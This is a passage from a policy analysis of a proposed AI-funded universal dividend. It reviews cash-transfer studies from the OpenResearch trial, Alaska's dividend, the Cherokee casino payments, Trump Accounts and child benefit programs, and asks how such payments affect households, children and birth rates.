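The largest recent American trial comes much closer to a dividend. The payment went to one named adult, didn't shrink with earnings, and continued if that person married or separated. From November 2020 to October 2023, OpenResearch, a nonprofit lab, randomly assigned 1,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 to receive $1,000 a month and 2,000 others to receive $50 a month (Bartik, Broockman and colleagues, 2024). Participants lived in Illinois and Texas when they enrolled, in households with an average income of about $30,000. On average, 97 percent of them completed the surveys, so the trial avoids the dropout problem that the Seattle and Denver experiments had (The 19th, 2024). The 19th also reported that Sam Altman and OpenAI had contributed more than $24 million.

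By the third year, 56 percent of recipients had moved at least once, compared with 51 percent of the control group, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. Recipients were also 4.2 percentage points more likely to be paying for their housing. At the start, many had lived with friends or family to save money, and some used the payments to get a place of their own. Leaving a relative's home doesn't always mean living alone. One recipient, Sarah, lived in her mother-in-law's house with several relatives and often clashed with her sister-in-law. When her husband found a job near the end of the trial, the extra cash helped the couple move to a townhouse with their two daughters.

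The poorest recipients searched for new homes more than anyone else, but they weren't clearly more likely to move. OpenResearch suggests that they may have needed more money than the trial gave them. For someone with very little, $12,000 a year can be enough to pay for a search but not for a deposit and rent for the length of a lease.

Partnerships changed less. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found no effect on its overall measures of household stability. This is better evidence than anything from the 1970s, because the payments didn't reward separation, the sample was large and few people dropped out. The trial covered three years and 3,000 young adults on low incomes, many of whom lived alone or with relatives, so the evidence on couples comes from a smaller group.

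The effect on how partners felt about each other is unclear. In *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics*, recipients in a relationship seemed to trust their partners more and to be in somewhat better relationships. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Spillovers*, an abstract by the same project's researchers for an April 2026 seminar, reported that recipients trusted their partners less and were less likely to say they were happy together. Because the result changed sign between two versions of the analysis, it isn't a good guide to what a dividend would do. Reports of violence by partners fell, particularly among women, but few participants reported any, and most of these estimates were no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested.

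Couples seem to have shared at least some of the payment, as the income-pooling model predicts. Income from other household members fell by about $1,700 a year, and partners were less likely to win a promotion or move to a better job. They may have felt able to work less because the household was receiving $1,000 a month.

The trial gave $1,000 to only one partner in a couple, so a man whose girlfriend was enrolled lost access to her payment if they split up. With a universal dividend, he would have his own payment, and both of them would find it easier to leave.

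Baby's First Years, a trial of smaller payments, had similar results. Researchers gave 1,000 low-income mothers in four American cities either $333 or $20 a month, starting shortly after they gave birth and regardless of whether they were married. After one year and after two, mothers who received the larger payment were about as likely to be in a relationship as the others, and the quality of their relationships was much the same. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out moderate effects in either direction.

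Help that pays for a home directly may do more. *The Private Production of Safety Outside Options and the Burden of Protection* (2026) uses data from a U.S. housing department trial that offered some families a permanent rent subsidy. Among 240 families with a partner present at the start, the offer raised the share who had separated and had a stable home of their own 37 months later by 12.5 percentage points. It lowered the share who had stayed together in unstable housing by 19 points. Separations may have risen by less than 12.5 points, because some of these people might otherwise have separated without finding a stable home. The families were also badly housed before the trial, so a subsidy that secured a home was worth far more to them than an ordinary dividend would be to most couples.

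### Germany's trial of people living alone

Germany's Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years from 2021, according to *Basic Income Pilot Project* by DIW Berlin, the economic research institute that ran the study with a basic income charity. Jürgen Schupp, who led the research, told UBIE, a European basic income campaign network, that the study mainly compared 107 randomly chosen recipients with 1,580 people who received no basic income.

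According to the Basic Income Pilot Project's *Study design*, everyone in the study was between 21 and 40, had a low or middle income and lived alone when it began. Choosing people who lived alone made the results easier to interpret, because the researchers didn't have to work out how couples divided the payment, and no participant's answers could influence those of someone else in the same home.

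In *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen*, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) reported that recipients didn't cut their working hours significantly, and that their mental health and satisfaction with life improved. Recipients spent almost 8 percent of the money on charity or on helping family and friends.

The trial can't answer most questions about living arrangements because participants already lived alone, with no live-in partner to leave or parental home to move out of. It could in principle show whether a basic income makes single people more or less likely to move in with someone, but with 107 recipients, even a fairly large change would be hard to tell from chance. Recipients' better mental health also doesn't show whether money eases tension between partners, since they lived alone.

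### What pensions did to older people's homes

Pensions last for life and retired people can plan around them, so they offer evidence that trials can't. Pensions go to older people, who are more likely than young adults to be choosing between living alone and living with their grown children.

The economic historian Dora Costa studied the pensions that the U.S. government paid to Union veterans of the Civil War. Men in equally poor health could receive different amounts depending on whether they could trace an ailment to their service, which helped her separate the effect of the money from the effect of illness. In *Displacing the Family* (1997), she concluded that a larger pension made elderly men substantially more likely to live apart from their relatives, and that rising incomes were the main reason more older Americans came to live independently before 1940.

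Later evidence from Social Security, the U.S. public pension, supports the same conclusion. In 1977 Congress changed the benefit formula so that people born a few years apart received noticeably different pensions for similar careers. In a 2005 study, Gary Engelhardt, Jonathan Gruber and Cynthia Perry used this difference to estimate that a 10 percent cut in benefits would lead more than 600,000 older households to give up their own homes and share with others. Many of the older Americans who lived with their children seem to have done so because they couldn't afford to live separately.

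By contrast, *Rearranging the Family?* (2005), by Eric Edmonds, Kristin Mammen and Douglas Miller, found no sign that South Africa's pension led older people to live alone. In the 1990s the pension paid older Black South Africans about twice the median income per person in Black households, and women could claim it from the age of 60. The paper compared households with women just below and just above that age. When a woman reached 60, women of prime working age became less likely to live with her, while young children and women around their early twenties became more likely to. A likely reason is that the pension let a grandmother support and look after grandchildren while their mothers went elsewhere to find work.

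Both findings are fairly firm because pension rules created the differences in income. They conflict because the families had different needs. American veterans' children could often support themselves, so veterans mostly used their pensions to pay for privacy. In South Africa, one pension might be the largest regular income in an extended family, so relatives had good reason to move in with the pensioner. A universal dividend would give those relatives their own payments, so fewer of them would probably move in.

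### Alaska and the size of the payment

Alaska has paid its dividend to individuals for more than 40 years, but there appears to be no published study of whether it changed marriage, divorce or household size. Researchers have mostly studied other effects. A 2019 review by the economist Mouhcine Guettabi covered work, spending, inequality, health and crime (Saport, 2019, *New ISER report*), and Alaska Business also mentions research on birth weight.

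Such a study would be difficult. Nearly every resident became eligible in 1982, leaving no similar group of Alaskans without the dividend. Researchers would have to compare Alaska with other states, but in the same decade an oil boom brought workers into the state and a crash then sent them away. The dividend is also small compared with the cost of a home. A payment of $1,200 once a year might cover a rental deposit for someone who already wants to leave, but it won't cover the rent in the months that follow.

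An AI dividend of about $1,000 a year would probably change few people's living arrangements, for the same reason. At $12,000 a year, the OpenResearch results suggest that people would move somewhat more, with little change in whether couples stay together. Nobody has tested a permanent payment large enough for every adult to live on. The pension evidence suggests that many people would use one to live apart from relatives, but pensioners' choices are a poor guide to whether younger couples would separate.

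A trial also can't show what happens when many people look for homes at once. OpenResearch's 1,000 recipients were too few to affect rents. If a large dividend led 1 percent of American adults to leave shared homes for places of their own, they would need about 2.7 million more homes, close to two years of construction at recent rates. Rents would rise, and some people would stay in shared homes as a result.

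## Children's shares: how much and who receives them

Adults can respond to a dividend by moving out or moving in together, but children live where adults choose. Young children also can't manage a bank account, so a government that includes children has to decide how much each child gets and who controls the money.

### Five ways to treat a child

A government could give children nothing until they turn 18, pay a parent a full share for each child, pay a parent a reduced share, hold each child's share in trust until adulthood, or pay parents a separate child supplement. The table shows how the $350 billion a year behind Sanders's estimate would be divided under each option, for a population of 267 million adults and 73 million children. It assumes a $500 supplement per child, taken from the same pool.

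| Option | Each adult | Each child | Cash to a couple with two children | Yearly change when one child turns 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing until 18 | $1,310 | $0 | $2,620 | Young adult gains $1,310 |
| Full share to a parent | $1,030 | $1,030 | $4,120 | Parents lose $1,030, young adult gains $1,030 |
| Half share to a parent | $1,150 | $580 | $3,460 | Parents lose $580, young adult gains $1,150 |
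| Full share in trust | $1,030 | $1,030, in trust | $2,060 | Young adult gains $1,030, plus the trust balance |
| $500 supplement to a parent | $1,170 | $500 | $3,350 | Parents lose $500, young adult gains $1,170 |

Because the pool is fixed, whatever children receive comes out of adults' shares. Compared with an adults-only rule, a full share for every child costs a childless couple $560 a year and gives a lone parent with one child $750 more. Putting children's shares in a trust costs adults just as much, but parents can't spend the money, so the couple with two children would have $560 a year less to live on than under the adults-only rule while both children were under 18.

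A supplement taken from the pool works like a reduced share, except that legislators set it in dollars. If the pool fell by half, a child's half share would fall by half, but a $500 supplement would stay at $500 and each adult would get only about $520. Congress could instead pay for the supplement from general taxes. Adults would then keep their $1,310, and the supplement would cost taxpayers $36.5 billion a year.

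The cost to adults looks smaller over a lifetime. Let *P* be the yearly pool and *b* the number of births each year, and suppose that everyone lives *L* years, so the population is *bL*. A person who holds a share from birth receives:

*L* × *P* / (*bL*) = *P* / *b*

With payments to adults only, a person receives:

(*L* − 18) × *P* / (*b*(*L* − 18)) = *P* / *b*

The totals are the same, so in a stable population paying children mostly moves money from a person's adult years to their childhood. But people who are already adults when the dividend begins would lose out, because they would get the smaller adult share without ever having received a child's share. Payments for children would also go to their parents, who might not spend the money on the children.

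Turning 18 matters most if children's payments are held in a trust. After 18 years at $1,030 a year, a young adult would collect about $18,500, or $29,000 if the trust earned 5 percent a year. Dividing the AI Futures Project's projected pool for 2035 among Americans of every age would give each about $785,000, and 18 yearly payments of that size would total $14 million.

### Alaska's rules for collecting a child's dividend

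Alaska pays a child's full share to an adult sponsor. Each child needs one sponsor, who must have their own application on file before the state pays, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *APPLYING FOR A CHILD*. Under the Alaska Administrative Code's *Application on behalf of a child*, the sponsor is normally a parent or legal guardian with lawful and physical custody. Someone else who is raising the child, such as an aunt, can apply if the child has no other sponsor and has lived with that person for most of the qualifying year.

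In Alaska, a child's claim to a dividend depends partly on an adult's. A child living with a parent who has just moved to the state generally has to wait until that parent or another sponsor qualifies. Children can still be paid if their parent missed the filing deadline or lost their own dividend because of a criminal conviction. But a parent's eligibility isn't enough to make a child eligible. In the Alaska Office of Administrative Hearings' *In the Matter of O, B, F, J, and N.T & L.T*, a mother argued that her six children should receive 2025 dividends because their father qualified. The state had refused because the children hadn't lived in Alaska for all of 2024.

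Separated parents often both apply for their child's dividend. Alaska won't split it, so the Permanent Fund Dividend Division writes to each of them and holds the money until all but one withdraw with a notarized form or a court names the payee. A custody order usually isn't enough because it doesn't mention the dividend, according to the division's *COMPETING APPLICATION STATUS*. If the parents never settle the dispute, the child can claim the money within two years of turning 18.

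This avoids having officials judge which parent does more of the caring, but it lets an angry parent block a payment by filing a form. A government could pay each parent half, but a father who sees his daughter twice a month would get as much as the mother who raises her. Dividing the payment by the nights a child spends in each home would be fairer, but officials would have to check the nights. The simplest improvement would be to require every new custody order to name a payee.

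The U.S. tax authority had the same problem in 2021, when it based monthly child payments on earlier tax returns. Some separated parents take turns claiming a child. A father who had claimed his son for 2020 could receive the 2021 payments even though it was the mother's turn. She could still collect the full credit, but he might have to repay the money unless his income was low enough.

Teenagers usually can't collect a dividend for themselves. In Alaska, a 16-year-old with a job still needs a sponsor to apply for her, unless she is married or a court has declared her independent. If she has a baby, she can apply for the baby's dividend while her own parent applies for hers.

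Alaska's filing deadline can produce odd results for teenagers turning 18. The Alaska Administrative Code's *Application for a prior year dividend* lets people claim dividends that nobody claimed for them, but only for years when they were still minors at the end of the application period. One teenager turned 18 on March 7, 2017, and neither he nor his mother applied by the March 31 deadline. The Alaska Office of Administrative Hearings upheld the state's refusal to pay him. If his birthday had been in April, he could have claimed the dividend later. A national program that pays automatically would avoid most such losses.

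### Children in state custody

The section on children in state custody in Alaska Statutes' *Permanent fund dividend* requires the state to apply for a dividend each year for every child in its care and keep the money in trust with interest. The young person receives it at 21, or from 18 if no longer in custody, and a court can order an earlier payment. If a relative or foster parent also applies, the state pays the dividend on its own application, according to an Alaska Supreme Court opinion published by FindLaw.

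A child who stayed in custody through the five dividends from 2022 to 2026 would have about $8,500 plus interest, while a child living with their parents might have nothing saved, because the parents could spend each dividend. As of 2006, the dividend law barred minors from suing the state over how a parent or guardian used the money (Alaska Statutes, 2006).

Alaska Statutes' *Permanent fund dividend* (2010) allowed the state to release the trust's money once a child had returned to their parents or had been adopted for a year. The current law drops both grounds, so the savings normally stay in place until the young person is an adult. The Alaska Legislature's *SB 322* would have offered a similar trust to all families by letting parents put a child's dividend into a state fund instead of taking the cash.

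The draft Universal Dividend Act would pay foster parents instead. That helps with the costs of looking after the child now, but foster children move between homes, and a foster parent who already receives a state allowance needs the dividend less than an 18-year-old leaving care without family support.

### The Cherokee casino payments

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in western North Carolina, has held every child's share in trust. After a casino opened on its land in the 1990s, the tribe set aside half of the proceeds for equal payments to members of every age. Copeland, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning*, put the average payment at $5,000 or more a year. Adults received their money twice a year, while children received theirs when they finished high school, or at 21 if they didn't graduate.

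Researchers were already following 1,420 local children, about a quarter of them American Indian, who were 9, 11 or 13 in 1993, so they could compare families before and after the payments started, and tribal children with neighbors who received nothing. *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes*, published in 2010 by Randall Akee, William Copeland and three colleagues, is the best-known analysis. It compared the younger children, who lived at home for more of the payment years, with the older ones, and made the same comparison among non-Indian neighbors to allow for other changes.

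In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year gave children about one more year of schooling by age 21 and cut their chance of committing a minor crime at 16 or 17 by 22 percent. Parents didn't work noticeably less, and relations between parents and children improved. However, a 2013 study by Akee and colleagues found that children from the poorest homes gained more weight as young adults than those from better-off homes.

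Copeland and his colleagues followed the same people to age 30. After adjustment for family circumstances before the casino opened, former recipients reported about a third as many anxiety symptoms as non-Indian participants and half as many symptoms of depression. They also had better health and finances, with no clear difference in alcohol problems or social relationships. *Intergenerational effects of a casino-funded family transfer program on educational outcomes* extended the comparison to their children. Third graders scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in reading and math if their mothers had ten more years of payments during childhood.

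The children's own shares were locked away, so this result doesn't directly support paying children a dividend. A tribal couple with four children had the same dividend cash to spend as a tribal couple with none. The benefits during childhood therefore came from the parents' money or from something else that changed at the same time, such as the jobs the casino brought or the services the tribe funded with the other half of the proceeds.

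The trust makes the results in adulthood harder to interpret. By age 18, the youngest group had built up about six years of payments, or $30,000 before returns, and the oldest only two years, or $10,000. The youngest group's better outcomes could come from their parents' having more years of extra income, from their own larger payout, or from the stronger reason it gave them to finish high school. Copeland's comparison by number of tribal parents helps somewhat to separate these explanations. Children with two tribal parents did better than those with one, even though both would usually have had their own trust fund. But the two kinds of family may differ in other ways.

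Researchers don't seem to have systematically tracked what young people did with the lump sum. Issie Lapowsky reported in *Wired* in 2017 that it had grown to more than $100,000 for an 18-year-old, and that the tribe had decided to pay it in installments, the last at 25. Some evidence suggests that large sums carry risks. In a 2011 study of the tribe, Tim Bruckner, Ryan Brown and Claire Margerison-Zilko found more accidental deaths than expected in the months when the casino made its big payments. Most of those payments went to adults, so the danger extends beyond teenagers.

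### Trump Accounts

The United States began its own version of the trust option in 2026 with Trump Accounts, the children's investment accounts that Congress created in 2025. According to the IRS's *Trump Accounts*, a child needs a valid Social Security number and must still be under 18 at the end of the year the account is set up. Starting on October 1, 2026, the Treasury enrolled eligible children automatically, but a parent or other authorized adult has to claim the account before managing it.

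The government adds $1,000 only for U.S. citizens born from 2025 through 2028, and only if an adult requests it on a tax form. Automatic enrollment doesn't trigger the payment, so the families least attentive to tax forms are the most likely to miss it.

Parents can't withdraw money from a Trump Account during childhood. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Accounts* (2026), the savings go into low-cost funds that track U.S. stocks until the start of the year in which the child turns 18. After that, the account follows ordinary retirement rules. The young person usually owes tax on withdrawals, plus a 10 percent penalty before age 59½ unless the money goes toward college, a first home (up to $10,000) or some other exempt costs. At a steady 7 percent return, $1,000 at birth would grow to about $3,400 by age 18, before tax and inflation.

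A poor 18-year-old could also lose some benefits because of the money in the account. The government doesn't count the accounts when it decides whether a child qualifies for Supplemental Security Income, but as of June it hadn't issued rules for the years after 18. Food stamps, Medicaid and student aid also have asset tests for at least some applicants. A national dividend held in trust would need a rule that keeps recipients from losing benefits because of the balance, much as Alaska's "hold harmless" rule does for its annual payment.

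Opening an account is easier than getting a family to use it. *Trump Says Musk Is Giving SpaceX Stock To Millions Of Kids* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reported that in the first week, families claimed fewer than 1 percent of the 60 million accounts the Treasury had opened automatically. A week is too short to judge by, but Britain had a similar problem over a longer period. Its government opened Child Trust Funds for children born between 2002 and 2011, and in September 2024 its tax authority said that more than 670,000 young adults hadn't claimed theirs, worth about £2,200 on average. Trustees of a children's dividend would have to find recipients when they turn 18, because many won't know that the money exists.

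### Gifts of company stock

Private donors have started to use these accounts to hand out shares. Michael and Susan Dell pledged $250 to each of 25 million children aged 10 and under who were born too early for the federal $1,000 and live in ZIP codes with median incomes below $150,000. On October 19, 2026, Elon Musk promised every child in America one share of SpaceX. In November he doubled the offer to two shares, one of which would come from him and the other from the company (Berkowitz, 2026, *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*).

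At the closing price that day, two shares were worth about $255. The company would issue new shares for its gift, reducing existing shareholders' stakes by about 0.5 percent, according to Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*. Musk owns about 45 percent of the company, so he would bear nearly half the cost of its gift as well as the full cost of his own. Giving children shares of a fixed dividend pool would similarly reduce the other recipients' shares.

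"Every child" also needs a definition. SpaceX (2026) promised shares to "every currently active Trump Account" but hasn't said whether unclaimed accounts count as active. If they don't, most children could miss out. Families generally can't sell donated stock for five years or until the childhood rules end, whichever comes first. A 17-year-old who receives a share in December 2026 and turns 18 in 2027 could sell it in January 2027. A baby's share couldn't be sold for five years, and the proceeds would stay in the account until the baby grew up.

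Musk has since said he will give another share every year, which would make the gift more like a dividend. It would still depend on his decision and on one company's stock, which fell about 13 percent between his two announcements.

In *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, Cannon (2026) proposed a counterpart for adults. The accounts would hold an index of technology stocks, and people could cash out gains roughly every two years. Giving $1,000 to every American over 18 would cost about $270 billion. Cannon estimates that limiting the accounts to households with less than $500,000 in wealth would cut this to $190 billion. That limit would bring back a couple penalty, because two people with $300,000 each would qualify while living apart but lose their accounts if they moved in together. Cannon also suggests that philanthropists could start with a $5 billion pilot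 for a million people.

### When parents receive cash

Most evidence on how money affects children comes from payments to parents. In Alaska, Brett Watson, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer estimated in 2019 that an extra $1,000 in dividends lowered the chance that a young child was obese by as much as 4.5 percentage points. Lindsey Bullinger, Analisa Packham and Kerri Raissian found in 2023 that an extra $1,000 in a baby's first months cut the chance of a referral to child protection services by age three by about 2 percentage points, or a tenth. Both studies compare families that received different amounts, and families that received more in one year may also have lived through a better economy, though the researchers tried to allow for this.

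The expanded Child Tax Credit of 2021 served as a national child supplement. Congress raised the credit from $2,000 to as much as $3,600 for a child under 6 and $3,000 for an older one, and extended the full amount to parents with little or no income. From July to December, most families received half of it in monthly payments. Child poverty, by the Census Bureau's broader measure, fell from 9.7 percent in 2020 to 5.2 percent in 2021, helped by pandemic relief checks, then rose to 12.4 percent in 2022 after the expansion and the checks had ended. The bureau counts the credit as income, so most of the fall came directly from adding the payments to family income. This is evidence that the payments reached poor families, but not of how families used the money.

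Paul Shafer and colleagues used survey data to estimate in 2022 that the monthly Child Tax Credit payments of 2021 reduced the share of households with children that didn't have enough to eat by about 26 percent. Several studies found no clear drop in parents' employment. Kevin Corinth, Bruce Meyer and colleagues had predicted that 1.5 million parents would stop working if the expanded credit became permanent, partly because parents would no longer need earnings to receive it. The studies can't test that prediction, because the payments were temporary and lasted only six months.

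Baby's First Years tested whether money itself changes young children's development by giving low-income mothers either $333 or $20 a month. Mothers who received the larger payment spent more money on books, toys and other things for their children, and more time on activities such as reading. At age one, their children seemed to show more of the fast brain activity that researchers associate with later language skills, although the difference was uncertain.

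Kimberly Noble and colleagues reported in 2025 that, at age four, the two groups were about equal in language, self-control and related thinking skills, social and emotional behavior, and brain activity. The researchers had chosen these four measures in advance, so they could not search for a favorable one afterward. The trial could have detected a gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation, so a smaller gain remains possible.

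OpenResearch's trial of $1,000 a month had broadly similar results. Parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely, but the children's schooling changed little.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the size of the payments. A Cherokee family with two tribal parents received about $10,000 a year, when tribal families in the study typically had incomes below $20,000. In Baby's First Years, the difference between the groups was $3,756 a year for families with incomes of roughly $20,000. The Child Tax Credit was closer to the Baby's First Years amount and lasted one year.

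The children were also different ages. Cherokee payments began when the children were about 12 to 16, and many of the gains concerned crime, schooling and mental health, which researchers can't measure in a four-year-old. Effects of early payments could still appear in ten years, but that possibility isn't a reason to assume them now.

Researchers also measured different outcomes. Extra money can prevent a missed meal or an eviction within weeks, while vocabulary depends on years of care, conversation and schooling. The most consistent findings from Alaska and the tax credit concern food, health and safety, which cash can improve quickly.

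The studies also differ in how comparable their groups were. Baby's First Years assigned payments by lottery, so its two groups should have differed only in the money. Pandemic relief reached both groups, though, and may have made the extra $313 a month matter less. The Cherokee studies compare two communities that differed before the casino opened. Their estimates are large for a modest sample, and some of the gains may come from jobs, clinics or changes in tribal life. The *Annual Research Review*, a survey of American cash programs and young people's mental health, describes one finding that suggests the money itself helped. Psychiatric symptoms fell among children whose families the casino lifted out of poverty and stayed high among those whose families remained poor.

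The trial is the better guide to how an AI dividend near $1,000 a child would affect early learning, and it tested payments almost four times as large. Such a dividend probably wouldn't raise test scores, but a government could reasonably expect children in poor families to eat better and live with somewhat less hardship.

### Whether a child is an owner or a cost

If the dividend is a return on common property, a six-year-old has as good a claim to a full share as her mother. Excluding the child counts her interests and her mother's as one person's.

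The best reply is that an owner's money shouldn't pay for someone else's obligations. Parents already have a duty to feed and house their children. Under the Uniform Transfers to Minors Act, which nearly all American states have adopted, spending a child's property on the child doesn't discharge a parent's duty of support. If the dividend belongs to the girl, her parents shouldn't put it toward the rent, and a trust is the consistent choice. But a trust would leave her poor household with less each month so that she could be richer at 18. She would probably choose better food and a warmer bedroom now if she could.

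People who see a child as a cost that parents bear would pay whoever cares for the child, and only while the care lasts. Since a child generally costs less than an adult, a reduced share or a supplement would be enough, and childless adults wouldn't pay for more than that.

This argument gives no clear reason for basing only children's payments on need. An adult receives the full dividend even if he owns his house outright or lives with his sister. A strict cost rule would also have to pay more for disabled children and lone parents' children. The government would then be running a family benefit, which may be a good idea but requires information that a dividend was meant to do without.

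An adults-only rule is easier to defend than either side usually recognizes, because every child becomes an adult. With a stable population, people receive the same lifetime total as they would if children were also paid, so waiting until 18 for the dividend resembles waiting until 18 to vote. But many families are poorest while their children are growing up, and a promise to pay later depends on AI companies and legislators two decades from now.

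While the dividend is around $1,000, the strongest option is to pay a child's full share to the parent who looks after the child. This is simple, costs each adult about $280 a year, and pays less than a child costs to raise. At $15,000 a person, a government could still give children an equal share but pay only part of it to the parent. Child weights range from 0.3 to 0.6 of an adult's needs, so the parent might receive $4,500 to $9,000 a year, with the rest held in trust for the child. The trust would hold at least $108,000 by age 18 before any returns, about what Cherokee teenagers were collecting when the tribe decided to pay them in stages.

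## Effects on births

A dividend can change how many children people have in two ways. Money for adults raises a family's income, which may let it afford another child (the income effect). A share paid for each child also lowers the cost of having one (the price effect). A dividend paid only to adults has just the income effect, while equal shares for people of every age have both.

Extra income doesn't always lead parents to have more children, because they may spend it on a bigger home or a better school for the child they already have. *Universal Child Benefit and Child Poverty* (2024) suggests that in the poorest families this choice can outweigh the wish for another child. Higher wages also make it more expensive to stay home with a baby. A dividend avoids that problem because extra income that doesn't come from work won't reduce the time parents spend caring for their children, as Costanzo,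 Magnuson and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Research Note on Unconditional Cash Transfers and Fertility*. Even so, studies of individual families tend to find very small income effects and large price effects, according to *Universal Child Benefit and Child Poverty*.

### What a child's share is worth at birth

The price effect depends on how much a family expects to receive for a child. If a parent collects *s* dollars a year for *n* years and the interest rate is *r*, the payments are worth this much on the day the child is born:

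*V* = *s* × (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ) / *r*

A full child share of $1,000 a year for 18 years, at 3 percent interest, is worth about $13,750. Parents who are short of cash would value the later payments less. At 10 percent, a rate closer to what they might pay to borrow, the same share is worth about $8,200.

Scott Alexander gave a figure of $25,000 a year for Plan A's early payments, which would go only to adults. If children received the same amount, each child's share would be worth about $344,000 at birth, which is far outside the range researchers have studied. It is also more than most families spend on a child. The U.S. Department of Agriculture estimated that a middle-income couple would spend about $234,000 on a child born in 2015, up to age 17. Many parents would therefore come out ahead with a $25,000 share, while a child would still cost them a lot of money with a $1,000 share.

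### Earlier births and more births

A payment can also lead people to have the same number of children sooner. In the first few years of data, this looks much like a rise in the number of children people ever have.

Suppose 1,000 women turn 30 each year and each has one child at that age. A new payment then leads women to have the child at 29 instead. Births double in the first year because both the 29-year-olds and the 30-year-olds give birth. After that, only the 29-year-olds do, and births return to 1,000 a year. If the payments end and women go back to waiting until 30, there are no births for a year. The table compares this with a payment that leads one woman in ten to have a second child, in the same year as her first for simplicity.

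| | Births a year before | First year of payments | Later years | First year after payments end | Children per woman while payments last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing effect only | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total effect only | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1.1 |

Demographers use two measures that respond differently. Let *f*(*a*, *c*) be the share of women born in year *c* who give birth at age *a*. Then:

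total fertility rate in year *t* = sum of *f*(*a*, *t* − *a*) over ages 15 to 44

completed fertility of women born in year *c* = sum of *f*(*a*, *c*) over ages 15 to 44

The total fertility rate, which news reports usually give, combines the birth rates of women of different ages in a single year. Completed fertility is the average number of children that one group of women has over their lives. In the timing example, the total fertility rate rises from 1 to 2 in the first year while completed fertility stays at 1.

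Completed fertility takes decades to measure. Women who were 15 when Alaska's dividend began in 1982 didn't reach 45 until 2012. Most studies of child payments therefore measure births over a few years, when timing effects are largest. In Canada, Parent and Wang found that births rose in the short run after a 1970s reform of family allowances, but that women did not end up having more children.

### Alaska's dividend and its birth rate

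In Alaska, parents collect their own share and one for each child, so the dividend has both effects. Payments for a child start with the year of birth, so a baby born on December 31 qualifies a year earlier than one born the next day.

Yonzan, Timilsina and Kelly (2020), in *Economic Incentives Surrounding Fertility*, compared Alaska with other states before and after 1982. Their main method, a synthetic control, estimates what would have happened without the dividend by using the weighted mix of other states that best matched Alaska before it began. In the published version, they found that from 1982 to 1988 Alaska had 11.3 more births a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 than this estimate, an increase of 13.1 percent. Births rose by 12.4 percent among women aged 20 to 24, 14.3 percent among those aged 25 to 34 and 16.9 percent among those aged 35 to 44. They didn't rise among teenagers,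 and the abortion rate didn't change. The economists concluded that women had planned the extra births. They also found shorter gaps between births, which suggests that part of the increase came from women having children sooner.

The comparison spans Alaska's oil boom and crash, which changed the state's population after 1982. Matching Alaska to other states on pre-1982 data can't fully correct for those changes.

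In *Examining the Effects of a Universal Cash Transfer on Fertility*, Cowan and Douds (2022) used changes in the size of the dividend over time instead of a comparison state. They found that births rose one and two years after larger payments. They estimated that two years of average payments, instead of two years of the smallest ones, would raise births from 80.03 to 86.53 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, or about 8 percent. The effect was largest for first births and among disadvantaged women, and they found no change in abortions. Couples who already want a baby may have one sooner after a large payment, so this method is particularly likely to detect changes in the timing of births.

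The size of the payment seems to matter. Jilani's *Can a universal basic income solve America's baby bust?*, an article about the study, reports that the dividend raised births only once it reached a certain level.

Luo and Zhou (2026), in *A Cohort-by-Age Approach to Fertility Policy Evaluation*, tried to separate changes in when women have children from changes in how many they have. They used a monthly U.S. household survey from 1976 to 2025, with about 250,000 records of Alaskan women, to compare births in Alaska and other states among women of the same age and birth year. They then split each difference into a part that depends on the woman's age and a part that depends on her birth year. The age part adds up to zero over her life, so it captures births that come earlier or later. The birth-year part measures the difference in her total number of children.

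One study of Alaska's dividend found a large effect on the timing of births. The dividend raised the chance of giving birth in a given year most for women in their early twenties, by about 1.7 percentage points more than the average effect across all ages, and had the least effect on women in their mid-thirties. Completed fertility rose by about 0.1 births per woman among early cohorts, with the largest gains among women born in the late 1960s. The projected effect is close to zero for women entering their childbearing years now. Alaska's total fertility rate rose much more in the mid-1980s than completed fertility ever did.

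These results are consistent with the 16.9 percent rise among women aged 35 to 44 in the 1980s. Women in that age range have few babies, so 16.9 percent of their births is a much smaller number than 12.4 percent of births among women in their early twenties.

The estimate of zero for younger women is less certain than the early rise. Women born in the 1990s can still have children, and Luo and Zhou had to assume that the dividend shifts the timing of births in the same way for every generation. Their test found no evidence against this assumption, but it would miss some kinds of change. The dividend has also lost value after inflation, so a weaker response today might reflect a smaller payment.

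### Payments that come with a child

Alaska's figures don't separate the rise caused by the children's shares from the rise caused by the adults' own. Several governments have made payments only for children, and the results of those payments give a better measure of the price effect.

From 1988 to 1997, Quebec paid parents an Allowance for Newborn Children, which eventually reached C$8,000 for a third or later child but was much smaller for a first. Milligan (2002), in *Quebec's Baby Bonus*, concluded that it increased family size, but at a high cost per extra birth. In a 2005 article, he compared eligible families with similar ones elsewhere in Canada and estimated that births rose by about 12 percent on average and 25 percent among families who qualified for the full C$8,000.

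Researchers disagree about whether the increase lasted. Kim found little permanent effect. Malak, Rahman and Yip looked at completed fertility in *Baby Bonus, anyone?* and found both a temporary and a permanent rise. Middle-income families responded most, and the effect was large for third and later children, for whom Quebec paid the most. That pattern suggests a price effect, since a general improvement in Quebec's economy wouldn't obviously favor third births.

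Israel provides the best evidence for separating the effect of price on births from the effect of income. It pays a monthly allowance for each child. A change in the allowance for the next child alters the price of having one, while a change in the allowances for existing children alters only the family's income. In the early 2000s the allowance was about 850 shekels (roughly $200) for a fifth or later child. In 2003 the government cut the allowances, and families then received 144 shekels a month for a newborn, regardless of how many siblings it had. Cohen, Dehejia and Romanov (2013), in *Financial Incentives and Fertility*, followed more than 300,000 women from 1999 to 2005.

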